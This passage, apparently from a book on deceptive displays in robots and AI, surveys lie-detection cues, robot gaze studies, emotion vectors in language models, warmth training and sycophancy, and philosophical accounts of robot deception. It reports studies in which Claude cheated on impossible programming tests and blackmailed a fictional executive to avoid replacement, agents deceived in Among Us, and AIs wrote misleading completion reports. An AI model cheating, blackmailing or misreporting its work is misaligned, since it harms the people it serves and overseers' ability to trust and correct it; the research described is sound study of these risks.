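The large early differences shrank as evidence accumulated. Pitch still differs a little, but a difference of 0.21 means that a randomly chosen lie is higher-pitched than a randomly chosen truth only about 56% of the time. The figures for self-touching are a further reason to doubt the gestures that seemed to give away selfish players in DeSteno's first experiment, since two of those four were touching the hands and the face. (Lying and playing selfishly are different things, of course.)

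*Reading lies* (2019) calls the known nonverbal cues to deceit "faint and unreliable". Some researchers still hope that combinations of cues will work better. In one experiment, sensors in full-body suits distinguished lies from truths with 74% accuracy, but pedestrians don't have such sensors. According to *Lie Detection*, people detect lies better when they use systematic methods to analyse what somebody says.

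### What a machine can leak

A robot blinks nervously only if a programmer wrote the blink or a neural network learned it from recordings of people. Machines do give off accidental cues, such as a pause while the software waits for a reply from a server, but the length of the pause doesn't depend on whether the answer is true.

In *RoboLeaks* (2025), Esposito, Rossi and colleagues propose making robots deliberately show signs of deception when they lie. They describe an experiment in which a robot helps a student with Mastermind, a code-breaking game, and sometimes praises a bad guess to keep the student motivated. In one condition, the robot would widen its eyes as if afraid during the false praise, blink 50% more often, raise its pitch slightly and stumble over words. They predict that students would trust this robot more than one that lied without these signs, but less than an honest one.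 They had not tested this when they published the proposal.

A robot could be programmed to give a much more reliable sign of lying than people do. Blinking barely distinguishes human liars from honest people, but if a robot blinked faster only when it lied, anyone who knew the rule could always tell whether it was lying. But only a designer who wanted people to notice the lies would install such a signal. People who got used to robots that looked nervous when they lied might also become more willing to believe a calm one.

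### Two glances at a table

People can use a hint deliberately built into a robot's behavior, sometimes without noticing it. In *Nonverbal Leakage in Robots* (2009), Mutlu, Yamaoka and colleagues first filmed two pairs of men playing a guessing game. One player secretly picked one of fourteen objects on a table, and the other asked yes-or-no questions to identify it. The pickers often glanced at their object just before answering.

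The researchers then gave this habit to two robots. Geminoid is an android that closely resembles a man, while Robovie has a stylised, clearly non-human face. Twenty-six Japanese students each played eight rounds with one of the robots. A hidden operator controlled the robot's speech. In half of the rounds, the robot looked at its object for 400 milliseconds before two of its first three answers. In the other rounds, it paused for the same length of time without looking.

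Students needed fewer questions (p = 0.04) and less time (p = 0.02) when the robot glanced. In separate tests for each robot, the time saving was significant for Geminoid (p = 0.05) but not for Robovie. More students reported noticing Robovie's glances than Geminoid's, but several of them hadn't thought the glances meant anything. Students who noticed the glances did no better than those who didn't.

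Mutlu and colleagues suggest that a lifelike face leads people to read a glance as a sign of what the robot has in mind. The evidence for this is thin because a significant effect in only one small group doesn't show that the groups differed, as with the two versions of Pepper in the last section. A follow-up with 12 people found no clear difference in how easy the robots' gaze was to read. Participants identified the right object 40% of the time with Geminoid, 32% with Robovie and 38% with a human, compared with 7% expected from guessing.

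The glances helped only students with pets, half of the sample. Perhaps living with a dog teaches people to watch its eyes, but the researchers had not hypothesized an effect of pet ownership, and the result needs replication.

The glances were honest because the robot always looked at the object it had picked. The researchers could just as easily have made it look at a different object, and a student who did not notice the glance could hardly have decided to ignore it.

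### An avatar that seems to hide something

A language model can now decide when an avatar's body should appear to contradict its words unintentionally. *When Words and Bodies Disagree* (Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella, 2026) sorts mismatches between speech and body by their purpose. A deadpan face can strengthen sarcasm, and a warm smile can soften criticism. In a leak, the body undercuts the words against the speaker's wishes. In one scene, a woman tells her best friend, who is about to move away, that she is happy for her, but her face suggests otherwise.

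The researchers wrote or generated 18 scenes in which the speaker's behaviour should clash with their words, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to choose the speaker's expression, gaze, head movements and tone for the last line. The model chose clashing behaviour in 4 scenes when it saw only that line, in 12 when it also saw the earlier dialogue, and in 16 when it read a description of the relationship and setting. It did so in all 18 once the researchers named the kind of mismatch they wanted. Softened criticism was the hardest kind, and even with the full description the model chose a mismatch in only one scene out of three.

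The researchers then animated some of these choices on a virtual woman and ran three studies with videos in which the words were the same and only the face and head differed. In the first, 49 people chose which of two speakers had the more positive attitude. Of these, 43 chose the friendly version of a thank-you over the sarcastic one, and 46 chose a warm version of a mother's remark about her son's bad grades over a stern one.

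In the second, 39 people rated the speaker's emotions, and the nonverbal behaviour shifted their ratings in the intended direction. They also rated the mother's sentence itself as more positive when she looked warm (3.05 out of 5, against 2.36).

In the third, 57 people rated whether the speaker was being sarcastic, was being indirect to manage the listener's reaction, or was revealing a feeling by accident. The mismatched videos scored higher than the matching ones on all three, but the effects were modest. The sarcastic video averaged 2.99 for sarcasm, about the midpoint of the scale, compared with 1.98 for the matching one. People identified the accidental display of feeling most clearly as accidental, though they could not reliably tell it from sarcasm. The results come from one character and a handful of videos, which lacked the tone of voice the model had specified.

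These studies measured whether viewers got the impression each display was designed to give. Software had selected every movement, including those that looked involuntary. It selected averted gaze most often for leaks, which matches a popular belief about liars, although Levine finds almost no link between eye contact and lying. Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella warn that others could use the technique to fake sincerity or leakage for commercial or political ends. For example, a sales avatar could seem to let slip that it privately prefers the more expensive product.

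### When the action is also a display

Watching what a machine does, rather than its face, is sensible but may not be enough, because actions can deceive too. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of deception in AI agents playing a simulated version of the game Among Us. Two of the eight players are secretly impostors, who try to eliminate the others without being seen. The other six do small jobs around the map and try to work out who the impostors are. Everyone meets occasionally to argue and vote.

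In 192 games with varying agent designs, the impostors' deceptive actions correlated more strongly with winning than their false statements did. The highest correlation was 0.43 for an action and 0.21 for a kind of statement. The game's rules partly explain this difference, because impostors win by eliminating players and some of the actions counted as deceptive were ways of doing so.

A second experiment compared six AI models. The three most successful impostors pretended to do ordinary jobs 12.6 times per game, while the three least successful did so 1.9 times. This is limited evidence that blending in works, because six models are very few and the first experiment found no such link (a correlation of −0.07).

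The other players seldom exposed the impostors. They won 105 of the 192 games, 98 by finishing their jobs and only 7 by voting out both impostors. These players were AI agents too, so people might have done better. The game also required the impostors to deceive, and the agents could barely play without a map of everyone's position, so the results are weak evidence of how often a real robot would behave like this. But they do show that an action can be a display. If a robot yielded whenever a safety inspector was present, it would look deferential, but the inspector could not infer from this how it behaved at night with no inspector there.

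### A wrong tip from a cheerful lamp

People can also suspect robots of plotting when the robots are only following a script. In *Scammed By Robots* (2025), Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel had 48 participants at Reichman University in Israel bet chocolate coins on which of three shuffled cards was the ace. There were two robots, both shaped like desk lamps. The "Dealer" played against the participant, and the "Advisor" recommended a card and bobbed up and down cheerfully when the participant won.

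The Advisor was right in each of the first nine rounds. In the tenth, a double-or-nothing bet, it gave half the participants a wrong tip that cost them all their winnings. The two robots then turned towards each other and celebrated. Only one participant in each group had ever tested the Advisor's recommendation.

Of the 24 people who lost, 18 talked about the robots' intentions in interviews, and 16 of them described deliberate deception. One said "it was their plan all along". The other two thought the Advisor had made a mistake. A researcher had actually run both robots from another room. The people who lost also reported more negative attitudes to robots in general than the other group, but the researchers measured these attitudes straight afterwards, and they may have faded.

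People saw the wrong tip and the celebration together, so it's unclear which made them suspect a plot. If the Advisor had drooped instead of celebrating, more people might have taken the same wrong tip for an honest mistake.

### One encounter and many

Nine good tips in a row are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. If the Advisor had had the same chance of being wrong in every round, its record would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 28% at the 95% confidence level, because a robot that is right 72% of the time gets nine in a row about once in twenty attempts. At the same confidence level, someone who has seen a crouching robot yield 20 times out of 20 can rule out only failure rates above about 14%. Ruling out failure rates above 1% takes about 300 encounters without a failure.

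The calculation also assumes that the robot's behaviour doesn't change. The Advisor was wrong only in the round with the most at stake, and a robot that has yielded for years could behave differently after a software update.

Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, reviewed 16 studies in which researchers programmed robots to deceive people. Participants often missed the deception or noticed it late. Practice helped with some tricks but not others. A robot that headed for a false target and then switched to the real one fooled people at first, but they learned to expect the switch. They stayed uncertain when a robot mixed honest and misleading movements.

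In another study, students played a game in which a robot announced the winners and sometimes falsified the results to even out the wins. They struggled to tell when it did this. They grew more suspicious when the robot started honestly and later falsified results, but not less suspicious when it falsified results first and then became honest. Seeing a robot behave honestly first may therefore help people notice when it stops.

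Whether people think a robot is cheating on purpose also depends on how it cheats. In games of rock-paper-scissors, players thought the robot was cheating deliberately when it changed its hand after seeing theirs, but more often attributed it to a malfunction when the robot announced the wrong winner. People may therefore be more willing to excuse a robot's false statement than a dishonest action.

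Esposito and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low to moderate. Of the review's 2,663 participants, 1,565 came from a single study. The review included only behaviour that the original researchers had called deceptive, which leaves out many everyday displays, such as a nod triggered by a timer.

A pedestrian who sees only a robot's crouch has to rely on someone else having tested that kind of robot. They can learn more by waiting another second to see whether it stops, but only if the outcome is visible in time. Someone who asks an avatar about tablets can't tell from its gentle voice whether the advice is right, and many pleasant conversations won't help unless they find out how the earlier advice turned out.

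## Is there anything in an AI system for the display to match?

Suppose a patient tells an avatar that a new tablet makes them dizzy, and the avatar says in a gentle voice that it is sorry. The voice could match a felt state, if the system feels sorry. It could match an internal representation, if a pattern in the network stands for concern and influences the reply. Or it could match a disposition, if the system tends to look after patients, for example by telling them to ring a doctor even when they would rather not.

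Even in people, feelings and conduct don't always match. A tired pharmacist may feel nothing for a customer and still check every prescription, while a loving grandfather may give terrible medical advice. The evidence for what someone feels also differs from the evidence for how they act.

| What the gentle voice might match | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| A felt state | A well-supported theory of which systems have feelings, and a way to check whether this one qualifies |
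| An internal representation | A pattern of network activity that appears when concern is appropriate, and that changes the output when researchers strengthen or weaken it |
| A disposition | A record of what the system does in many situations, including some where looking after the patient costs the operator money |

### Whether the system feels anything

Some people who deny that language models feel anything think that feeling requires a living body with needs. Others point out that a network trained on human writing would produce sentences about feelings whether or not it had any. People who consider the question undecided reply that there is no agreed theory of consciousness, so nobody knows whether a body is necessary. They can accept the point about human writing, because it removes a reason to believe in machine feelings without showing that there are none.

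An AI system's answer to a question about how it feels is weak evidence of whether it has feelings. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, how it felt about the possibility of being retired. An early version, before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, denied having a strong sense of self-preservation. The finished model wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". The training may have given the model a feeling or only changed its wording, and the answers would look the same either way. Models can also make false statements about themselves, as when an older one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

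Models may also have limited access to their own processing. According to a summary of a July 2026 Anthropic paper in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude can report on only a small set of its internal representations, while much more goes on automatically. Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether a language model could have experiences. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that resemble an emotional person's and depend on representations inside the network, which researchers can study directly.

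### How researchers find an emotion in a network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers, called activations, that it updates layer by layer. If the model represents fear, a particular pattern of higher and lower activations should recur whenever fear is relevant. This pattern is a vector, or a direction in the space of possible activations.

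To find such vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about characters who felt that emotion. They recorded the activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and calculated

emotion vector = average activation for that emotion − average activation across all emotions.

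They then removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text. They measured an emotion in a new conversation by calculating how far the activations pointed along its vector. They strengthened the emotion by adding some of the vector to the activations while the model was writing, a method called steering. A steering strength of 0.05 means the added vector is one-twentieth as long as a typical activation.

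The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully reported taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The messages differed by a single digit, but the larger dose is life-threatening. The "terrified" vector was clearly more active for the larger dose just before the model replied.

At that same point, the vectors predicted the emotional tone of the reply well (a correlation of 0.87). The "loving" vector also rose there in all eight conversations in the comparison, whether the user had lost a job, complained about a useless answer or shared a fact about honey. So this model's warm tone does match something inside the network, which is the preparation of a caring reply. But the model seems to prepare one for almost everybody, so a user can learn little from the tone about how the system will treat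 them in particular.

The researchers found no lasting mood. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the same vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters. A separate detector, trained to identify emotions that speakers were hiding, picked the right one of fifteen 76% of the time in conversations like those it was trained on. On ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training examples. The network may still recover a mood when necessary by looking back at earlier text. But there is no good evidence yet that an avatar that looks sad all afternoon has a continuous sadness inside its language model.

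### Desperate but composed

Strengthening some of these vectors changed what the model did as well as how it sounded. In one experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, so it had to admit this or cheat. In another, Claude played an office email assistant called Alex, which learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an earlier version of the model for the office experiment because the finished one too often recognised the set-up as a test. The table shows how often the model cheated on one of the programming tasks and how often it used the affair for blackmail.

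| Behaviour | No steering | Towards "desperate" (strength 0.05) | Towards "calm" (strength 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the programming task | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Blackmailing the executive | 22% | 72% | 0% |

When the researchers steered the model towards desperation, it cheated on the programming task with no visible emotion in its text. When they steered it away from calm, it cheated just as often, but its text filled with capital letters and outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." An avatar reading these texts aloud would sound composed in the first case and alarming in the second, so someone who judged the risk of cheating by tone would catch only the second.

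The representation can also be active while the model's output stays polite, even when researchers haven't artificially steered it. In one transcript, the "desperate" vector was high while the model planned its blackmail, but its email to the executive was careful and professional. The researchers also found a pattern for "deflected" emotion, which appears when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. The network therefore seems to represent the difference between having an emotion and showing it, at least for characters in a text.

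The results for nervousness count against preferring a confident assistant. Steering the model away from nervousness made it blackmail more often, and its reasoning became self-assured and expressed few moral doubts. Hesitation in this model may therefore be connected to caution, but a hesitant voice that a designer adds afterwards has no such connection.

Steering shows that a representation can change a model's behavior, but not how much it does so in ordinary use, when nobody is adding to it. The vectors are also only one of many influences on behavior. Still, the basic method has worked for other traits. Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier research that found directions for sycophancy and "evilness", and an experiment in which Arditi and colleagues stopped models from refusing requests by removing a single direction. Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience laboratory, compares this work to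 psychiatric monitoring and intervention in its commentary *how emotions affect llms*, but considers it debatable whether the results reveal anything about biological brains.

Looking inside a model may become more necessary. Anthropic's interpretability researchers now put more effort into monitoring activations because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

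### Deference without flattery

People who see a submissive display mostly want to know what the system will do, whatever its network represents. Deferential behavior means yielding to someone who has the right to decide, accepting correction, and stating disagreement openly instead of hiding it or quietly acting on it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used an instruction that describes this well. Under it, the model should argue loudly against a rule it finds unjust but leave the final decision to humans.

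Sycophancy is agreeing in order to please. Suppose an owner tells a household robot to put a wool jumper in a hot wash. A deferential robot warns that the jumper will shrink, then washes it hot if the owner insists. A sycophantic robot praises the idea and washes it hot. A third robot says nothing and washes it cold, which saves the jumper but takes the decision away from the owner.

The deferential and sycophantic robots end up doing the same thing, so a tester can't tell them apart by their actions alone. The tester could vary the owner's beliefs and decisions separately. If the owner says "I think wool is fine in a hot wash", a deferential robot should still say that wool shrinks. If the owner says "I know, do it anyway", it should run the hot wash. The owner has the authority to decide how the jumper is washed, but a correction about a fact should change the robot's answer only if the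 owner gives a good reason.

Bowed heads and soft voices make this distinction harder to see, because they suit both robots equally well. The sycophantic robot may even seem more submissive, since it never contradicts anyone.

### Warm models that get more wrong

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer style changes what a model tells people. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the content exactly. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers.

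The warm models made more mistakes. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. As an example of the difference, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) describes the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, while a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response". (The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average in its main analysis was 7.4.)

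What users said about themselves and their beliefs also mattered.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |

These figures come from separate statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. But the larger gaps for sad and mistaken users are worrying, because those users most need an avatar to be right. It would have been a mistake to treat a warmer tone from these AI models as a reason to trust the answer.

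Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics tests, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training on these conversations did not by itself make models much worse.

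*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes the conclusion, arguing that the accuracy loss may come from the training conversations rather than from warmth. It adds what it considers the fair comparison, a model trained on the same conversations with no particular tone. It also includes models trained with a reward for empathy instead of rewritten examples.

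Comparison with the cold models doesn't fully resolve this objection. Suppose training on these conversations lowers accuracy by 5 points in any style, warm wording lowers it by another 2, and cold wording raises it by 5 because blunt answers contain less waffle. The warm models would then lose 7 points and the cold ones none. This would look much like the published result, even though warmth caused only 2 of the 7 points lost. A neutral version would reveal this by losing 5 points.

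However, Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar effect when they instructed three models to be warm, without any new training. This effect was smaller and less consistent, but the training conversations can't have caused it. So warmth itself probably causes some of the damage, though how much is still uncertain. Companies that customise companion avatars with this kind of data would have a problem whether the cause is the warmth or the conversations.

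Sofroniew and colleagues' steering experiments also support a link between warmth and agreement. In one, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test with a sealed, dated painting. Strengthening the "loving" vector led the model to call the paintings "a profound gift", while weakening it made the model reject the belief more bluntly. Across their tests, strengthening the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors increased sycophancy, and weakening them increased harshness.

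A model can be kind without flattering people, since the unsteered model was both polite and honest. In another example, a user has stopped talking to most people and asks the model not to object. The "loving" vector was highly active both before and after assistant training, but the earlier version spoke of "maintaining our special connection", while the finished model told the user directly that it was concerned. We therefore can't tell from a representation of love alone whether a system will say something unwelcome.

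Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, suggest how developers might separate warmth from giving in. They found that warmth training also makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety rules), although Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such weakening on their own test of harmful requests. To counter this, Cheung and Yang rewrote the users in the training conversations to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. A model trained on warmth only in friendly conversations may learn to associate it with saying yes. Conversations with difficult users give it examples of refusing kindly.

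In everyday use, warmer replies may still be less rigorous. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), based on 300,000 conversations, places warmth and rigour at opposite ends of a single scale. The scale describes which values tend to appear together in Claude's replies, and doesn't show that a reply can't combine the two.

### How far a trained character carries over

A disposition has to hold across situations, and developers can't train a model on all of them. Kutasov and colleagues describe this problem in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, whose safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat without software tools. The models behaved well in chat but sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests that gave them tools such as email. The researchers now think the main cause was this gap in the training, which left the models to fall back on patterns from the stories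 and other texts they had first learned from.

The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples, very similar to the tests, in which the AI declined to misbehave. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI declined, the rate fell to about 3%. The most useful explanations came from a model that had been told to object openly but let humans decide. Its instructions also asked for honesty and respect for rules, so the improvement can't be attributed to deference alone.

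Training on a small set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice worked even better. It reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, and the resulting model also did best on a broader assessment that looked for many kinds of misconduct. By contrast, training on examples close to the tests can produce a model that passes them but misbehaves elsewhere. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped blackmailing people in the tests, but it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models did.

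In a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage research, the model misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Part of its trained character seems to depend on the name. This should worry companies that put a general-purpose model inside a branded character. A hotel that calls its avatar Sophie, or an owner who has a desk robot play a butler, might get less of the character that the developer tested. The test covered only one model in a fictional scenario, and later training may have reduced the effect, but a buyer could easily check by running the developer's own tests with the avatar's name and instructions in place.

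Similar training can also produce different dispositions. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about their intended values before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could still adopt different values, depending on the documents. Someone who saw only the examples could not predict how either model would behave in a new situation.

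Other results are less encouraging. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. The choice of documents made little difference in realistic chat and tool-use tests. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the benefits of their documents survived later training. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, documents and training methods all differed, but together they suggest that success depends on details nobody fully understands. Lindsey also writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only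 in narrow contexts.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character the company intends Claude to have and acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. Measuring the gap between intended character and behaviour requires looking at what a system did as well as its account of what it did. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AIs sometimes write reports that convince reviewers they have finished something when they haven't, occasionally even when the reviewer was looking for that kind of cheating. A conscientious tone in a report is also a display, and a tester who graded only the reports would be measuring how well the system writes them.

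### From words to movement

All of these experiments tested language models that produce text, sometimes including commands to software. In many robots, a separate program decides how to move, as the second section described, so even a perfectly deferential language model would control only part of the robot's behavior.

A hypothetical delivery robot meets 100 people in a corridor. Twenty of them speak to it, so its language model decides what to do, and it gives way to 19. With the other 80, the navigation software decides alone, and the robot gives way to 40. It gives way in 59% of encounters overall, but anyone who tested it by talking to it would measure 95%.

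An emotion vector has the same limitation. Strengthening "calm" inside the language model might make the robot speak more gently or choose different errands, but it can't make the navigation software brake earlier unless the model sends that software a command. Warmth training might make a robot agree too readily that a blocked fire exit is fine without affecting how close it drives to people's feet. The Claude 4 models' good behaviour in chat did not fully carry over to using tools, even though a single network did both, so there is little reason to expect such behaviour to carry over to a separate program that never received the training.

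Some newer robots use one network for both language and movement, so their speech and movement could be more closely connected. Researchers could look for a direction in such a network that becomes active when the robot is about to give way, strengthen it, and measure the robot's stopping distance. If the robot spoke more softly but stopped no earlier, they would have found a representation of sounding deferential.

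## Is a display with nothing behind it a deception?

A customer asks a shop robot which of three kettles to buy, priced at 25, 45 and 90 euros. The robot bows, lowers its gaze and says "whatever you prefer". Everything it says about the kettles is true, but its sales software then shows the 90-euro one first, returns to it twice, and mentions the cheapest only if the customer asks.

Most people would probably find this sly, but it is harder to say whether the robot has misled the customer about its feelings, its plans or the kind of thing it is. Philosophers disagree about which of these matter. To separate them, we can compare this robot with a second one that bows and speaks in exactly the same way, but whose software shows all three kettles in order of price and accepts whatever the customer chooses. We assume that neither robot feels anything.

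### A definition built on expectations

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher (2020) defines a robot as deceptive if it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people usually attach to that signal, and if this serves an ulterior end of the robot or of a third party. The signal can be a sentence, a movement or part of the robot's appearance. Most often it violates expectations by being false or misleading.

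The definition builds on an account by Isaac and Bridewell, who argue that people expect different things from different conversations. If a friend shows you a poem and you reply that they must have put a lot of work into it, you have avoided saying whether it is good, but friends expect that sort of tact. On this account, a speaker deceives when they break the expectations that apply for some further purpose. This doesn't require a false statement, and Isaac and Bridewell also count paltering, which means distracting somebody with an irrelevant truth. Danaher extends their account from speech to posture, gaze and appearance.

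The first shop robot meets all three conditions. It bows and says "whatever you prefer", people expect someone who does that to leave the choice to them, and the shop makes more money because the robot doesn't. The second robot does leave the choice to them, so it doesn't violate that expectation.

The third condition excludes displays that people simply misread. When the Fetch robot from the first section turned in a circle and onlookers thought it was confused, nobody gained from their mistake. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* would still class this as unintentional deception, because a feature of the robot raised expectations that nobody had foreseen. People often attribute human traits even to machines that nobody designed to look or act human, which *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* calls emergent anthropomorphism. But an accidental display can later meet the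 condition. If a shop discovers that customers take a robot's mechanical dip for a bow, and keeps the dip because sales went up, it now has an ulterior end, even though nobody has altered the robot.

Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question. In Rostand's play, Cyrano writes love letters for the better-looking Christian, and Roxane falls in love with a man who doesn't exist. The shop robot's customer is in a similar position, because the robot's good manners serve the shop's plan.

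The definition covers three forms of deception, which differ in what the signal is about.

| Form | What the robot misleads people about | Example in the kettle shop |
|---|---|---|
| External state deception | Something in the world outside the robot | It says the 25-euro kettle has sold out when it hasn't |
| Superficial state deception | A capacity or inner state that it lacks | It bows as though it were inclined to defer |
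| Hidden state deception | A capacity or inner state that it has | Its bow distracts the customer from its sales target |

According to Danaher, the first form raises no problem specific to robots. A medical robot that exaggerates an illness to sell treatment does wrong for the same reason a human doctor would. The other two forms are harder, and the shop robot's bow seems to belong to both.

### Can behaviour be false if behaviour is all there is to go on?

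Danaher thinks "superficial state deception", such as a robot looking hurt when nothing inside it hurts, is usually not deception at all. The argument depends on ethical behaviourism, the theory that if a robot consistently behaves as though it has some feeling, intention or ability, people are justified in treating it as though it really does, at least for ethical purposes. This is a claim about evidence and leaves open what feelings are made of.

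People already judge each other's feelings by behaviour. Someone in love can feel it, but their partner can only infer it from how they act. Other evidence doesn't clearly override behaviour either. Some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue and yet behave like anyone else, and nobody would conclude from a brain scan that their affection is fake. Danaher argues that if a robot whimpered as consistently as a dog does, we would need a better reason to ignore it than that dogs are made of flesh and robots are not.

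The behaviour has to be complete and consistent. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see. To find out, someone could check whether its gaze follows them around the room and whether it can describe their clothes. A robot that acts affectionately but works against its owner's interests is a false friend, because its behaviour is inconsistent, while one that shows some affection but doesn't do everything a human friend would is merely limited.

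In *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, Musiał (2023) objects that Danaher's approach leaves no way to identify superficial deception, because nothing in behaviour itself shows whether it is consistent or complete. Suppose B does everything a loving partner normally does but won't marry A, and A decides that B's love is false. In a second version, B marries A, and A thinks the love is real even though B then becomes much less attentive. In a third, A leaves B over the refusal to marry, and B treats a new partner, C, in exactly the same way, including refusing to marry, but C finds the love genuine. A and C have reached opposite conclusions about the same behaviour.

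Musiał allows that A may just be wrong about B, but points out that we would still need an explanation of B's behaviour to say who is right. B might object to marriage as an institution, or might be waiting for somebody better. So we should compare explanations of behaviour using whatever evidence bears on them, including how a robot was built and what its designers wanted. Musiał's final principle is very general, and Musiał admits that it doesn't settle any case by itself.

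Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, had made a related point about whether robots have moral status. The strongest version of the theory relies on inferring the best explanation of a robot's behaviour, so it can't rest on behaviour alone. In a later reply that Musiał describes, Danaher accepted that such inferences are legitimate. Danaher also conceded to another critic, Nyholm, that what goes on inside a robot matters, while maintaining that behaviour is ultimately the only evidence of it.

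The arithmetic from the first section shows how much this concession weakens the argument. If engineers install the same whimper in every robot, hearing it doesn't change the odds that a robot is in pain, however often it whimpers. Danaher could answer that a rich and varied repertoire is harder to install than a whimper. That answer is weaker now that there are language models, because, as the last section noted, they would talk about feelings whether or not they had any.

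Ethical behaviourism works much better for deference than for pain. Behaviour may or may not reveal pain, but a disposition to give way is itself a tendency in behaviour, so what a robot does across many situations is the most direct evidence anyone could have of it. Danaher and the critics should therefore reach the same verdict about the kettle shop. The first robot's bow is inconsistent with its selling, and the best explanation of the bow is that it helps to sell.

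The trouble is that the customer sees too little of the behaviour. Suppose 20 out of 100 customers would choose the 90-euro kettle if nobody pushed them, and 50 choose it when the first robot serves them. All 50 remember making a choice, and none of them can tell whether they are among the 30 whom the robot persuaded. The shop can see the pattern in its sales figures. An engineer could find the cause by reading the software, which is the kind of evidence Musiał wants to admit. (Danaher's original theory counted observable activity inside a brain as behaviour, and if activity inside a computer counts too, the two positions are closer than they look.)

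### The robot that looks away and keeps recording

In a 2017 law review article, Kaminski and colleagues imagined a robot that politely turns its eyes away from a person while a hidden camera keeps recording. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, and Danaher both use this robot as the standard example of hidden state deception. People relax when someone looks away because that person can no longer see them. An averted gaze also reads as submission, so the robot would look deferential while it recorded them.

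Leong and Selinger extended the example into a taxonomy of what they call dishonest anthropomorphism. As Danaher summarises it, the taxonomy sorts the ways humanlike cues can mislead people about what a robot is doing. Leong and Selinger draw on psychological research showing that humanlike features trigger humanlike expectations automatically. Someone who treats a robot as a person will assume it has a person's limits, and won't think to guard against, say, infrared vision. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and where they work differently from a human.

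Danaher objects that this conflates pretending to have a capacity with hiding one. A robot with dummy eyes may seem to look at you when it can't see, in which case it only pretends. If a robot turns its working eyes away while another camera records, it hides a capacity without faking any. Danaher thinks only hiding a capacity is a serious wrong in most cases, and calls it a form of betrayal.

Danaher takes the idea of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations, such as a purchase, from thick ones, such as friendship and family. A shared history and a sense of belonging hold a thick relation together, and the people in it owe each other loyalty. Danaher argues that a companion robot can enter a thick relation with its user, partly because companies sell it for that purpose. If the robot secretly works for somebody else, it betrays the user, and this is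 harder to excuse than ordinary commercial snooping. The maker can't defend the robot by saying it was loyal to the maker, because the maker is outside the relation.

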